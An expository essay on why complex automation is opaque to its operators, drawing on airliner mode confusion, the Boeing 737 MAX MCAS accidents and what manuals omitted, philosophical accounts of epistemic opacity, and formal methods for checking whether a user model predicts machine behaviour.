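# The opacity of complex automated and AI systems to the people who operate them

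## What an operator can and cannot see of an automated system

An automated system is opaque to someone who does not know the steps by which it turns inputs into behaviour. Most operators, the people who use or supervise a system but did not build it, do not know these steps. Researchers have studied the problem for decades in airliner cockpits, where the automation is complex, the operators are professionals and investigators record what went wrong. The same problem now arises with AI systems built on trained neural networks, whose procedures nobody wrote.

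An ordinary climb shows what a pilot can and cannot see of an aircraft's automation. Air traffic control clears an airliner to 12,000 feet. The pilot turns a knob until 12,000 appears in a small window, presses a button to start the climb, and watches. Thrust increases, the nose rises, and a label on the main display changes. A little below 12,000 feet, the label changes again without anyone touching a control, and the aircraft levels off. The pilot sees the control settings, the labels, a map of the route and the motion of the aircraft. The pilot does not see, and on most flights does not need to know, which software module is issuing the commands, which sensor supplies the altitude, what rule ends the climb, or at what height the computer has calculated that the level-off should begin.

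### The automated flight deck

The autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle sets the thrust. The flight management system (FMS) is the computer that stores the planned route and steers the aircraft along it through the autopilot and autothrottle.

Pilots instruct this equipment from two places, which Sarter and Woods (1993) describe in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. They use the knobs and buttons of the mode control panel to set immediate targets for airspeed, heading, altitude, and rate of climb or descent. They type a whole route, with its altitudes and speeds, into the control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen. When they then select lateral navigation (LNAV) and vertical navigation (VNAV) on the panel, the flight management system (FMS) controls the flight path, following the stored targets in order. Pilots tend to use the FMS for long stretches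 that go to plan, and the panel when an air traffic controller asks for a quick change.

Each way of flying is a mode, a setting that determines the automation's targets and how it responds to a given input. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, lateral and vertical control, according to a 2004 report by Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). The pilot can select a new mode, but modes also change automatically when the aircraft reaches a target, as in the level-off at 12,000 feet, or when a protective limit overrides what the pilot asked for. Labels on the main display, called mode annunciations, show which modes are active or armed.

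A mode annunciation gives the name of the mode an automated system is in, but the pilot has to remember what the system does in that mode. Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck the ground short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, shows why this matters. According to *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the pilot selected a mode for changing altitude on final approach, and the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle to stop the climb, and the autothrottle then switched to a mode labelled HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. The display showed the mode's name but not that airspeed was no longer being controlled automatically. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* found that the pilot had an inaccurate understanding of how the autopilot and autothrottle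 interact to control speed in that situation.

### Architecture, procedures and data flow

Knowing how a system works means knowing at least three things, and an operator may know one but not the others. Architecture is the set of parts and the connections between them. Procedures are the rules those parts follow, including the rules for switching between modes. Data flow is the path a value takes from the sensor or keyboard entry it came from to the calculations that use it.

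Boeing's designers laid out the 737 in the 1960s as two largely separate halves, as Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. Equipment on the left feeds the captain's displays, equipment on the right feeds the first officer's, and each side has its own flight control computer. If one side fails, the crew can transfer control to the other, but they must first work out which side has failed. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the captain's control column began to shake at take-off, warning of an imminent stall. Within seconds, alerts showed that the two sides disagreed about altitude, airspeed and the pressure that sets the feel of the controls. All of these were symptoms of one bad sensor on the left, which measured the angle at which the wing met the air. Unless a pilot has the two-sided layout in mind, such alerts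 look like several separate failures rather than a single fault on one side. The crew had to interpret them at very low altitude while the column was shaking.

Hidden procedures cause a different kind of problem. In vertical speed mode, the pilot selects a rate of climb or descent. If that rate is too steep for the aircraft to keep its airspeed within the permitted range, the automation abandons it and switches to level change mode, which flies to the new altitude under a different rule. The vertical rate can then change dramatically without any action by the pilots. Pilots of the 737-300 told Sarter and Woods that these "uncommanded" changes surprised them and that the displays made them hard to follow. The switch helps prevent the aircraft from losing so much speed that it stalls, but a pilot who knows vertical speed mode only as the mode that holds a rate has no reason to expect it.

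One incident that the same pilots reported involved data flow. Controllers had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but left the old cruise altitude in the FMS. When the aircraft later reached the displayed start of the descent, it did not descend, although autopilot, autothrottle and VNAV were all engaged. By the time the pilots had traced the cause to the old entry, the airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started down, the FMS used a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its calculated path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed. The crew had entered the altitude themselves but missed its connection to the start of the descent. Boeing's researchers found that some pilots make a related mistake. They assume that every VNAV mode takes its target altitude from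 the stored flight plan, which AeroSafety World reports is wrong.

### Opaque to whom?

Somebody knew each of these facts, since engineers wrote the switching rules and drew the wiring diagrams. A definition of opacity therefore has to specify who lacks the knowledge. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) provides the usual starting point, a definition written for scientific simulations that also applies here. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t exactly when X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, which are those that bear on whether and why to accept its result. It is essentially opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible to know all of them.

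Whether a system counts as opaque depends on what R includes, and Humphreys says only that this varies with the kind of process. One mathematician may count a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to list. People could likewise disagree about what R includes for an FMS. If R contains every arithmetical operation the computer performs in flight, the system is essentially opaque to its own engineers, because no human could check them all, but a competent engineer can know R if it contains only the rules and the sources of the data. For the pilot, R is presumably smaller still, containing only what bears on whether the aircraft will do what the pilot intends.

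The definition is also all-or-nothing. It counts a system as opaque both to a captain who has forgotten one switching rule and to a passenger who has never heard of an autopilot. San Pedro argues for a graded notion instead in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. The philosopher Claus Beisbart proposes to measure opacity by how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. This is closer to what pilots complain about, since they usually have trouble understanding why the system does what it does. But a measure for humans in general is too coarse for a cockpit, because the designer and the pilot know very different things. A graded definition should therefore still specify a person and a time, as Humphreys does with X and t.

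The trim system on the Boeing 737 MAX is an unusually clear example of a mechanism that engineers understand but pilots cannot see into. An electric motor tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose up or down. The pilot can command the motor with a thumb switch, and so can three pieces of software, including the autopilot and the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added so that the MAX would handle like the previous 737. Because a fault could make the motor run uncontrollably, a cut-off switch under the cockpit floor stops it when the pilot moves the column against the motion of the stabiliser. MCAS had to act while the pilot was pulling back, which would have triggered the cut-off, so the designers disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active.

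Barshi and colleagues expressed this logic in a formal model. Two inputs fully determine the outcome, the movement of the column and which software is in command. Pulling back stops the motor if the autopilot is driving the nose down, but not if MCAS is. The designer knows both inputs, but the pilot knows only the first, so the same pull appears to work or fail at random. The Lion Air crew had never been told that MCAS existed. The crew of the Ethiopian Airlines MAX that crashed five months later supposedly did know about it and about the procedure for switching it off, so knowing that a component exists is evidently not enough. Barshi and colleagues built their model after the accidents, when everyone knew which variable to look for. They argue that designers could draw such models in advance, which is plausible, though finding the one dangerous gap among many harmless ones would be harder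 than explaining it afterwards.

Why does a person lack the missing knowledge? Jenna Burrell, in a 2016 paper on machine-learning classifiers such as spam filters, separated three sources of opacity:

- Secrecy: a company or a state keeps the workings to itself, to protect a trade advantage or to stop people from gaming the system.
- Lack of technical training: the code may be open to inspection, but reading it is a specialist skill that most people do not have.
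- The scale and form of the computation: a machine-learning system works on so many variables at once, in a form so unlike human reasoning, that even a specialist with full access cannot follow how it reaches a result.

Disclosure helps when a system is opaque because of secrecy, and education helps when users lack training, but neither does much when the cause is scale. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) build on Burrell's point that opacity can lie with the user as well as with the system. They call a system opaque "in practice" when people could understand it but a given user lacks the skill or time, and "in principle" when no human is in a position to understand it. They add that skill alone may not be enough, because a developer may retrain a model every few weeks, before anyone has finished examining the last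 version.

Conventional flight software falls mostly under the first two of Burrell's headings, because it is proprietary and pilots do not train as programmers. Designers also deliberately leave most of the system's detail off the flight deck displays, because a pilot at low altitude with a warning sounding could not use it. This cause of opacity does not fit comfortably under any of Burrell's three headings. Some opacity therefore helps the operator, and the difficulty is in choosing what to leave out.

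### The pilot's mental model

Pilots fly these systems successfully every day without seeing inside them, so they must be relying on what psychologists call a mental model, the beliefs about how a system works that a person uses to predict its behavior. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, found few explicit definitions of the term in the literature and proposed one based on what a mental model does. It lets a person describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it operates and what state it is in, and predict what state it will be in next. They conceded that this definition hardly separates a mental model from knowledge in general.

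Researchers cannot directly inspect an operator's mental model of a system, so they infer it from behaviour. In an experiment by Kessel and Wickens that Rouse and Morris review, some people learned a control task by steering manually and others by watching an automatic controller do it. When both groups then monitored the automatic system, those who had steered did clearly better, even though they no longer had the feel of the stick. The experimenters concluded that the two groups had learned to attend to different cues. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the results reflect perception and response as well as belief. Other studies used people's actions or forecasts to reconstruct the models they seemed to be using, and these models differed systematically from the real system.

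A pilot can also understand an automated system well enough to counter it but not well enough to explain it to someone else. The Lion Air captain countered 21 MCAS activations with his thumb switch and kept the aircraft flying. According to Barshi and colleagues, the cockpit recording contains no remark from him about what he was doing, and he may not have been fully aware of it. When he handed over the controls, the first officer, who was probably under severe stress, did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

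Pilots' questions about automation show what they want from a mental model of it. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reported on three years of research with Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. More than half of the pilots with over a year on the type agreed that the automation still surprised them. Human-factors researchers have since summarized the crews' confusion as what they call Wiener's three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Some versions add a fourth: how did the aircraft get into its present mode?

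The questions differ in how much the operator must know to answer them. Mode annunciations partly answer the first. To answer the second, the operator must understand procedures and data flow, as the crew with the stale cruise altitude discovered. To answer the third, the operator must know both the rules and the current values they operate on, and some of those values are not shown on any display.

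When the pilot's answer to the third question is wrong, the result is an automation surprise, in which working automation does something its operator did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. They concluded that crews generally discover the mismatch when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays of the automation's state. Usually nothing serious follows, but by then the aircraft is already on the wrong path, and the crew has less time to correct it and only the remaining height and speed to work with.

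Barshi and colleagues describe a pilot's mental model of an automated system as the last in a series that begins with the designer's concept, which may itself be incomplete. Engineers turn that concept into a specified machine. Others then decide what information pilots will need, and put only that into the displays, manuals and training. Pilots form their mental model from the information they receive, and it fades without practice and narrows under stress. Detail is lost at each stage, much of it deliberately.

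## What manuals and training leave out

Much of this detail drops out between one document and the next. Engineers write requirements and code. The manufacturer then prepares safety analyses for the regulator and separate manuals for mechanics and pilots. Airlines build their training courses from the pilots' manuals. By the time pilots take these courses, they usually have no way of telling what is missing.

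### From the code to the classroom

The requirements and the code stay with the manufacturer and its suppliers, partly because they are trade secrets. The code can also differ from the requirements. Boeing's requirements for the 737 MAX called for every aircraft to show a warning, AOA DISAGREE, when readings from the left and right angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, differed by 10 degrees or more for ten seconds. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, the software delivered to Boeing showed the warning only on aircraft with an optional display that about 20 per cent of airlines had chosen. Boeing noticed this in 2017, decided that the missing warning did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

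In August 2018 Boeing produced a flight crew manual for Lion Air that described and pictured a warning that could not appear on Lion Air's aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing drafted a notice to airlines about this problem but never sent it.

In that case the code departed from its requirements. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the more dangerous errors lie in the requirements. In Dobbe's (2022) summary of her argument in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a company that contracts out its software adds a step between the people who understand the physical system and the people who program it, and the programmers receive incomplete requirements as a result. They can then follow the specification exactly and still produce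 unsafe software. MCAS, the 737 MAX trim software described in the previous section, largely fits this pattern.

The next documents go to the regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, where employees authorised to act for the agency did the checking. Two of the plans covered MCAS. A panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later concluded that the documents would not have shown the FAA's technical staff the system's architecture, its input signals or the limits of its authority. Separate groups had received pieces of the information, and nobody had put them together.

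The age of the design made this worse. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft certified in 1967, with new functions added to old ones. A US Department of Transportation committee found that the rules did not require anyone to assess the safety of the aircraft as a whole. According to the department's inspector general, the FAA first fully understood how MCAS worked in January 2019, after Lion Air flight 610 had crashed.

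Mechanics get much more detail than pilots do, including schematics and wiring diagrams, but their fault-finding manual is arranged by symptom. A mechanic who has the right fault code can go straight to a list of steps. Without the code, he has to search by words. The cockpit warning that the two airspeed displays differ reads IAS DISAGREE, but the manual calls the fault "speed disagree". When KNKT searched for the cockpit wording, it got 737 results in which a task step contained at least one of the two words. The correct task lists parts to repair or replace in order of likelihood, with the angle-of-attack sensor fifth, and has no step for measuring what the sensor reads.

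On the night before the accident, a Lion Air crew reported disagreements in airspeed and altitude and a warning light for the control-feel system. A mechanic in Jakarta flushed part of the left air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector, and released the aircraft after it passed the tests, with the faulty angle-of-attack sensor still in place. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude, so one bad sensor could explain both disagreements, but a list of parts does not show that connection. A mechanic who was thinking about how data flows between the parts might have suspected the sensor earlier.

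The flight crew operations manual is even shorter, and training courses are shorter than the manual. In *On automation and airmanship*, an essay in Air Facts Journal, a pilot recalls how instructors once taught new flight engineers to understand the temperature gauge by drawing an air-conditioning unit on the board and dismantling it piece by piece. When designers automated the unit, the gauge, the flight engineer's job and the lesson all disappeared. The essay also quotes a 2013 report from a US rulemaking committee, whose members accepted that older courses had included material pilots did not need but worried that knowledge of aircraft systems might now be too shallow.

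Time and money also limit what pilots are taught. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, reports that many airlines chose not to train pilots on functions the airlines considered too complex. They put a placard on the function to keep pilots from using it, or taught only a limited use of it. Pilots then have to discover the untaught behaviour for themselves, and it can be quite basic. On the autopilot in the study, turning the vertical speed wheel in an ordinary climb changes the rate at which the aircraft approaches its assigned altitude. Turning the same wheel while the aircraft is levelling off makes the autopilot abandon the level-off and fly away from that altitude. The mode annunciation is the same in both cases.

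Sherry worked for the avionics maker Honeywell, and he and his colleagues got these rules from design diagrams and the autopilot's software. Few airline instructors could have done the same, since they see only the manuals.

### What MCAS did

Boeing fitted the MAX with larger engines than its predecessor had, and mounted them higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In one test manoeuvre, a steep high-speed turn, pilots pulling back on the column felt the resistance ease, but FAA rules require a smooth transition. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, and it then chose software.

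KNKT describes how that software worked in the version that crashed:

- MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.
- One of the two flight control computers ran it, alternating from flight to flight, and that computer used only the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side.
- When the reading passed a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. The size of the movement also depended on the angle and the speed.
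- When the angle fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
- A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the thumb switch. Five seconds later, if the reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

If the sensor was stuck at a high reading, the angle never appeared to fall, so MCAS never moved the stabiliser back and kept repeating its push. The designers assumed pilots would use the thumb switch to cancel each push completely before the next one.

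In the original design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. According to KNKT, the stabiliser can move 4.2 degrees from level to its nose-down limit. The original MCAS would have needed seven activations to move it that far, and the redesigned one needed two.

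Boeing had previously built a more cautious MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. According to the House Committee, the tanker's version used at least two sensors, acted once per activation with limited power, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the column.

Even people inside Boeing misunderstood the MAX version of MCAS. In December 2015, one engineer asked whether a single failed sensor could trigger it. The following June, another asked what would happen with a faulty reading, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not do so in either accident. The chief project engineer, who approved the design, told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. All of these people had access to the specification. The software had become opaque to some of its makers because the project was large and each of them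 knew only part of it.

### How MCAS left the pilots' manual

In 2012 Boeing's designers sketched a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed to activate. They dropped it and used the existing failure light for the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabiliser automatically. In a 2014 internal email, they were still debating whether to tell pilots about a failure. They rated the failure minor if the crew received an indication and major if not, but also asked, "after all, what would the crew do?" The light would probably have stayed dark in both accidents, because MCAS did activate, but every MAX pilot would have learned from it that the system existed.

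Boeing employees began discussing the cost of new names in 2013. An entry in the company's compliance database read, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". New names meant changes to manuals and training, so a group of employees agreed to use the name MCAS only inside the company and describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. According to their minutes, they were concerned that presenting MCAS as new might lead to more certification work and more training.

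For commercial reasons, Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than 16 hours of "Level B" training to move to the MAX. The FAA grades such training from A to E. Level A can consist of reading, Level B can be a computer-based lesson with a test, and Level E requires a full simulator or an aircraft.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's senior managers approved the stronger version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA to ask whether the company could remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

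Boeing denies hiding anything. In a 2020 letter to the committee, the company's lawyer wrote that employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name to regulators and customers, and had called it new. A 2014 Boeing presentation to Southwest Airlines gives this some support. It included two slides about MCAS, although the information did not reach the airline's MAX pilots. The committee's staff, who are otherwise severe on Boeing, concede that it is hard to know whether the company meant to deceive or judged badly. The documents do show that Boeing considered the cost of a new entry, as well as its relevance to pilots, when deciding what went into the manual.

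### Two accidents and the months between

Lion Air flight 610 crashed after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left-hand sensor read too high. The crew had the shaking column and conflicting displays described in the previous section, but no AOA DISAGREE message to connect them. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots could see the trim wheels beside their seats turning, which was not strange in itself because the speed trim system also moves the stabiliser, most often during take-off and climb. KNKT considered it possible that a crew who had never heard of MCAS would mistake its movements for speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster.

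Eight days later, on 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about unwanted nose-down trim caused by a faulty angle-of-attack reading. It listed the symptoms and directed crews to existing procedures but did not mention MCAS. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, after removing a reference to MCAS from the draft. Boeing did not describe the function to airlines until 10 November, after they had asked for more information. According to Fortune (2018), Boeing's public position was that emergency procedures for such situations already existed. In January 2019 the company was still maintaining to the FAA that it had valid reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual. It proposed Level A training, which would have meant reading a text.

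Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa in clear weather, killing all 157 people on board. Its crew also faced a false angle-of-attack reading and several warnings at once, and MCAS activated four times.

### The case for leaving the cause out

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the omission before the committee in October 2019. He said the aim was to give pilots the information they needed to fly the aircraft, and no more than was useful. A Boeing official quoted in Air Facts Journal spoke of "inundating average pilots" with technical data.

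There is a good argument for teaching crews the right response and leaving the cause to the mechanics. Many faults can drive the stabiliser the wrong way, such as a stuck relay, a failed switch or a software error, and the crew deals with all of them by cutting the power to the trim motor and turning the trim wheel by hand. A pilot who stops to work out which fault has occurred loses seconds and may get it wrong. A procedure that starts from the symptom is faster, takes up less of the manual, is easier to remember, and also covers faults that nobody foresaw.

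The same Lion Air aircraft's flight the day before it crashed provides some evidence for the argument. MCAS activated, and the crew landed safely even though they had no more information about it than the crew who crashed the next morning. However, The Independent reports that a third pilot, travelling as a passenger on the flight deck, helped them resolve the problem. The Ethiopian crew apparently did know about MCAS, but they still crashed.

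But the argument only works if pilots can recognise the symptom, and Boeing assumed that they would. It expected an unwanted MCAS activation to look like a runaway stabiliser, a fault every 737 pilot trains for, in which the motor suddenly drives the stabiliser towards one end of its travel. With a faulty sensor, however, MCAS moved the stabiliser for a while, stopped when the pilot used the thumb switch, and started again five seconds later. The same sensor had also set off the stall warning and the disagreement alerts, which have their own procedures, so a crew trying to respond to the symptom had to choose among several. Knowing that one sensor could cause all of them, and that MCAS would keep acting on that sensor's readings, would have helped the pilots choose the procedure that mattered.

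Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a runaway stabiliser quickly. FAA guidance presumes that they recognise the problem and complete the procedure within four seconds. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) gives the figure as three seconds, apparently because it counts only the reaction and not the recognition. The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies supporting the guidance and found none. Analyses of real accidents suggested that pilots can take much longer.

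In November 2012 two Boeing test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser during a steep turn in a simulator. One, with good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and rated the outcome "catastrophic", because by then he could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding. An engineer asked his colleagues whether pilots who knew about MCAS and had been trained on it would respond quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not, so he evidently saw that speed might depend on knowledge. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee found no evidence that anyone passed it to the FAA, the airlines or the pilots.

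Two pilots in a simulator are too few to show much about how the average crew would do. The test was also easier than the accident flights because the pilots had only one fault to deal with. The NTSB found that Boeing never examined how the accompanying alerts would affect pilots' recognition of the fault. According to the Los Angeles Times, Boeing didn't simulate repeated activations either. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed them and judged them no worse than a single one. When Indonesian investigators simulated them, two activations without any correction left the control column too heavy to move. The NTSB also compared the two accident flights with the Lion Air flight that landed safely. It found that the pilots responded differently on each flight and that none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

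Boeing assumed that any crew would stop unwanted trim within four seconds, and this assumption supported its decisions to give MCAS a single sensor and to leave the system out of the manual. Its hazard assessment did not rate the failure as serious enough to require redundant sensors, and that rating relied on pilots recognising the fault. When the assumption proved wrong, the aircraft had no protection against a bad sensor reading, and the manual did not tell the crew what effects to expect.

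Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of information in the manual made it difficult for the Lion Air crew to diagnose the problem and apply the right procedure, which seems right. They did not show that the information alone would have saved the aircraft, and the Ethiopian crash is a reason to doubt it. Boeing has since changed its position on the manual. Its chief engineer for commercial aircraft told Congress in 2019 that pilots wanted more information and that Boeing would add it.

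### Why designers' and operators' models drift apart

According to Leveson, even a complete and accurate manual would go out of date. Dobbe explains that Leveson treats designers and operators as each having a mental model of the system, which they revise through feedback. The two groups get different feedback. Designers know the specification and the tests, while operators know the system in daily use, with its delays, false alarms and shortcuts.

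Over time, operators find good reasons to depart from the procedures that designers wrote. They may be short of time, their employer may reward speed, or experience may have taught them a safer method the designer never considered. What they actually do becomes a second working procedure alongside the official one. If nobody reports this back, designers keep planning for operators who follow the official procedure, and after an accident investigators can label any departure from it as operator error. Leveson thinks this is mistaken, because the working environment that produced the departure is still there for the next operator.

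She also holds that accidents often happen when the model someone uses to control a process no longer matches the process. The resulting action may be wrong, missing, badly timed, or stopped too soon. The Lion Air first officer stopped too soon, using the thumb switch too little to cancel each push. The account is broad enough to fit almost any accident in hindsight, which limits its value for prediction. It is more useful for drawing attention to the designer's model of the operator. Boeing's designers assumed a pilot who reacts in four seconds and always trims back to neutral, and they saw less evidence about real pilots than about the aircraft.

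Leveson proposes comparing and updating the models regularly through audits, incident investigations and reports from operators. Those reports depend on operators knowing what is worth reporting. After landing safely in Jakarta, the Lion Air crew logged the disagreements in airspeed and altitude and the control-feel light, but not that the stabiliser had been moving against the pilots.

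## How much of the machine an operator needs to know

Dennis Muilenburg's rule that pilots should get the information they need and no more than is useful is hard to apply, because it includes no test for whether a manual can omit a particular fact. Since the late 1990s, a small group of computer scientists and human-factors researchers has worked on such a test. They describe the machine as a set of states, and the information in the display and manual as a smaller set. A computer then checks whether an operator who followed the smaller description exactly would ever predict the machine's behavior incorrectly.

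### From the machine to the user model

Much of this work builds on a method by Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, and Asaf Degani, then at NASA. In *Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (2007), Heymann and Degani start from the machine and work towards the operator:

1. Engineers describe the machine as a list of states and the events that move it from one state to another. The operator causes some events, such as pressing a button, and the machine causes others by itself.
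2. They specify the operator's task, which fixes what the operator has to be able to tell and predict.
3. They sort the machine's states into classes. The operator must always know which class the machine is in, but for the purposes of the task need not tell apart the states inside a class.
4. They decide what the interface will report, which means deciding which states share a label and which events go unannounced.
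5. They write the user model, a description of the machine as the interface and manual present it. It has to predict the next class correctly after every event.

A user model is a document, not a pilot's beliefs about the machine. A pilot may have forgotten half of it or know things it leaves out. The method tests whether the document would be good enough if the pilot knew it perfectly.

*A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, 2013) lists three faults that Heymann and Degani look for when they run the machine and the user model side by side. Earlier sections include cases of all three.

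- In an error state, the machine is in one mode and the user model puts it in another. The Asiana pilot at San Francisco was in this position when he expected the autothrottle to hold his airspeed and it was in a mode that did not.
- In a restricting state, the operator can trigger a mode change that the user model lacks. Pilots are in one if nobody has taught them that turning the vertical speed wheel during a level-off cancels the level-off.
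- In an augmenting state, the user model contains an action that the machine will not accept. A 737 MAX pilot who pulled back on the column to stop the trim motor while MCAS was driving it met this fault.

### An eight-state transmission

Heymann and Degani's example is a vehicle transmission with three gears: low, medium and high. The driver changes gear by pushing a lever up or down. The gears contain eight states that differ in torque: L1, L2 and L3 in low, M1 and M2 in medium, and H1, H2 and H3 in high. The transmission moves between neighbouring states of the same gear by itself as speed and throttle change. The driver wants to know only which gear is engaged and which gear the next push of the lever will bring, not the torque state.

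The obvious display has three labels, LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH. It reports the present gear correctly at all times, so it seems to do everything the driver asked for. The trouble lies in what the lever does:

| Internal state | Lever up | Lever down |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 | medium | no lower gear |
| L3 | high | no lower gear |
| M1 or M2 | high | low |
| H1, H2 or H3 | no higher gear | low |

A driver who sees LOW and pushes the lever up will sometimes get medium and sometimes high. Practice can't help the driver predict which, because the display doesn't show whether the transmission is in L2 or L3. Both are low gear, but the gear the driver gets next depends on which one the transmission is in.

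The method compares the states in pairs to find which differences matter. For simplicity, assume that every push of the lever enters the new gear at its lowest state. Eight states make 28 pairs. In 21 of them, the two states belong to different gears, so the task requires the driver to tell them apart. Of the other seven pairs, two must also be kept distinct. L3 cannot share a label with L1 or L2, because the lever leads from L3 to a different gear than from L1 or L2. That leaves five pairs.

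So far the driver has no need to tell L1 from L2, since the lever takes both to medium. But the transmission can also shift by itself, from L1 to L2 or from L2 to L3. If the driver notices only a slight jolt each time, the two shifts feel the same, yet the lever leads to medium after the first and to high after the second. The driver then has to count the jolts, and so has to tell L1 from L2 as well. The four pairs of states that the driver still need not tell apart all lie within medium or within high, so the reduced model has five states: L1, L2, L3, medium and high.

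A better display lets the driver use an even smaller model. If a lamp lights whenever the transmission is in L3, the driver no longer has to count jolts. L1 and L2 can then share a label, and the model needs only four states: low, low with the lamp lit, medium and high. The driver can still predict every gear change without knowing what the torque states are for, how many there are in high gear, or what makes the transmission move between them.

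Engineers could also keep the display and change the gearbox. If the lever moved the gearbox from L3 to medium, as it does from L1 and L2, the three low states would merge into one and the original three labels would work. So when a user model is long, engineers have reason to consider simplifying the machine before they lengthen the manual.

### A new altitude at 9,000 feet

Degani and Heymann found the same fault in the altitude control of an airliner's autopilot. In their example, the aircraft is climbing to 10,000 feet. As it passes 9,000, air traffic control changes the clearance and the pilot enters a new target of 8,000 feet, which is below the aircraft.

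The aircraft may turn back and level off at 8,000 feet, or it may keep climbing with no altitude at which it will stop. The outcome depends on how the new target compares with a reference altitude that the autopilot stores but no cockpit display shows. The pilot sees the same labels and makes the same entry in both cases.

This is the same problem as the transmission's, but in a more dangerous setting. The interface shows two of the machine's states as one, and the same input has a different result in each. A longer manual would do little to help, because even a pilot who had memorized the rule could not apply it without knowing the reference altitude. The designers would have to display that altitude or change the rule so that it gives the same result in both states. A pilot who knows about the problem can at least watch the altimeter after making such an entry, but still cannot predict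 what the machine will do.

### Full control

Heymann and Degani ask whether the operator can predict the next mode. Combéfis and his colleagues go further and want the operator to know at every moment what the machine will accept and what it might do. *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) sorts events into three kinds. Commands are things the operator does to the system, observations are things the system does that the operator can notice, and internal actions are things it does that the operator cannot.

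Let S be the system and H the description the operator works from. Combéfis and his colleagues call H a mental model, although it is a formal description that someone has written out in full. Take any sequence σ of commands and observations that both S and H can follow, and let it lead to state s in the system and state h in the description. Write Aᶜ for the set of commands possible from a state and Aᵒ for the set of observations possible from it. H gives full control of S if, for every such σ and every pair of states it can lead to,

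Aᶜ(s) = Aᶜ(h) and Aᵒ(s) ⊆ Aᵒ(h).

The description lists exactly the commands the system will accept, and it allows for every observation the system can produce.

The condition treats commands and observations differently because mismatches in them have different consequences. H may list observations that S never makes, since an operator who expects a chime that never comes has usually lost nothing. H must include any alarm that S can produce, because otherwise the operator will not know what it means. If H lists a command that S does not accept, the operator will wait for a response that never comes. Omitting a command that S does accept causes no surprise, because the operator never uses it, but Combéfis rules this out too so that the operator can use everything the machine offers. This last requirement is too strict for airliners, because airlines deliberately leave some functions untaught.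 Combéfis also defines a looser version without it.

A program can test a manual against this condition. Combéfis turned part of a microwave oven's instructions into a small state machine and had a program compare it with a model of the oven. The comparison stopped at the first mismatch, and he corrected the instructions and ran the program again. The first three mismatches arose because the instructions did not mention that the user could open the door before doing anything else, that the oven signals when cooking is done, or that Stop works after the user has typed in a time.

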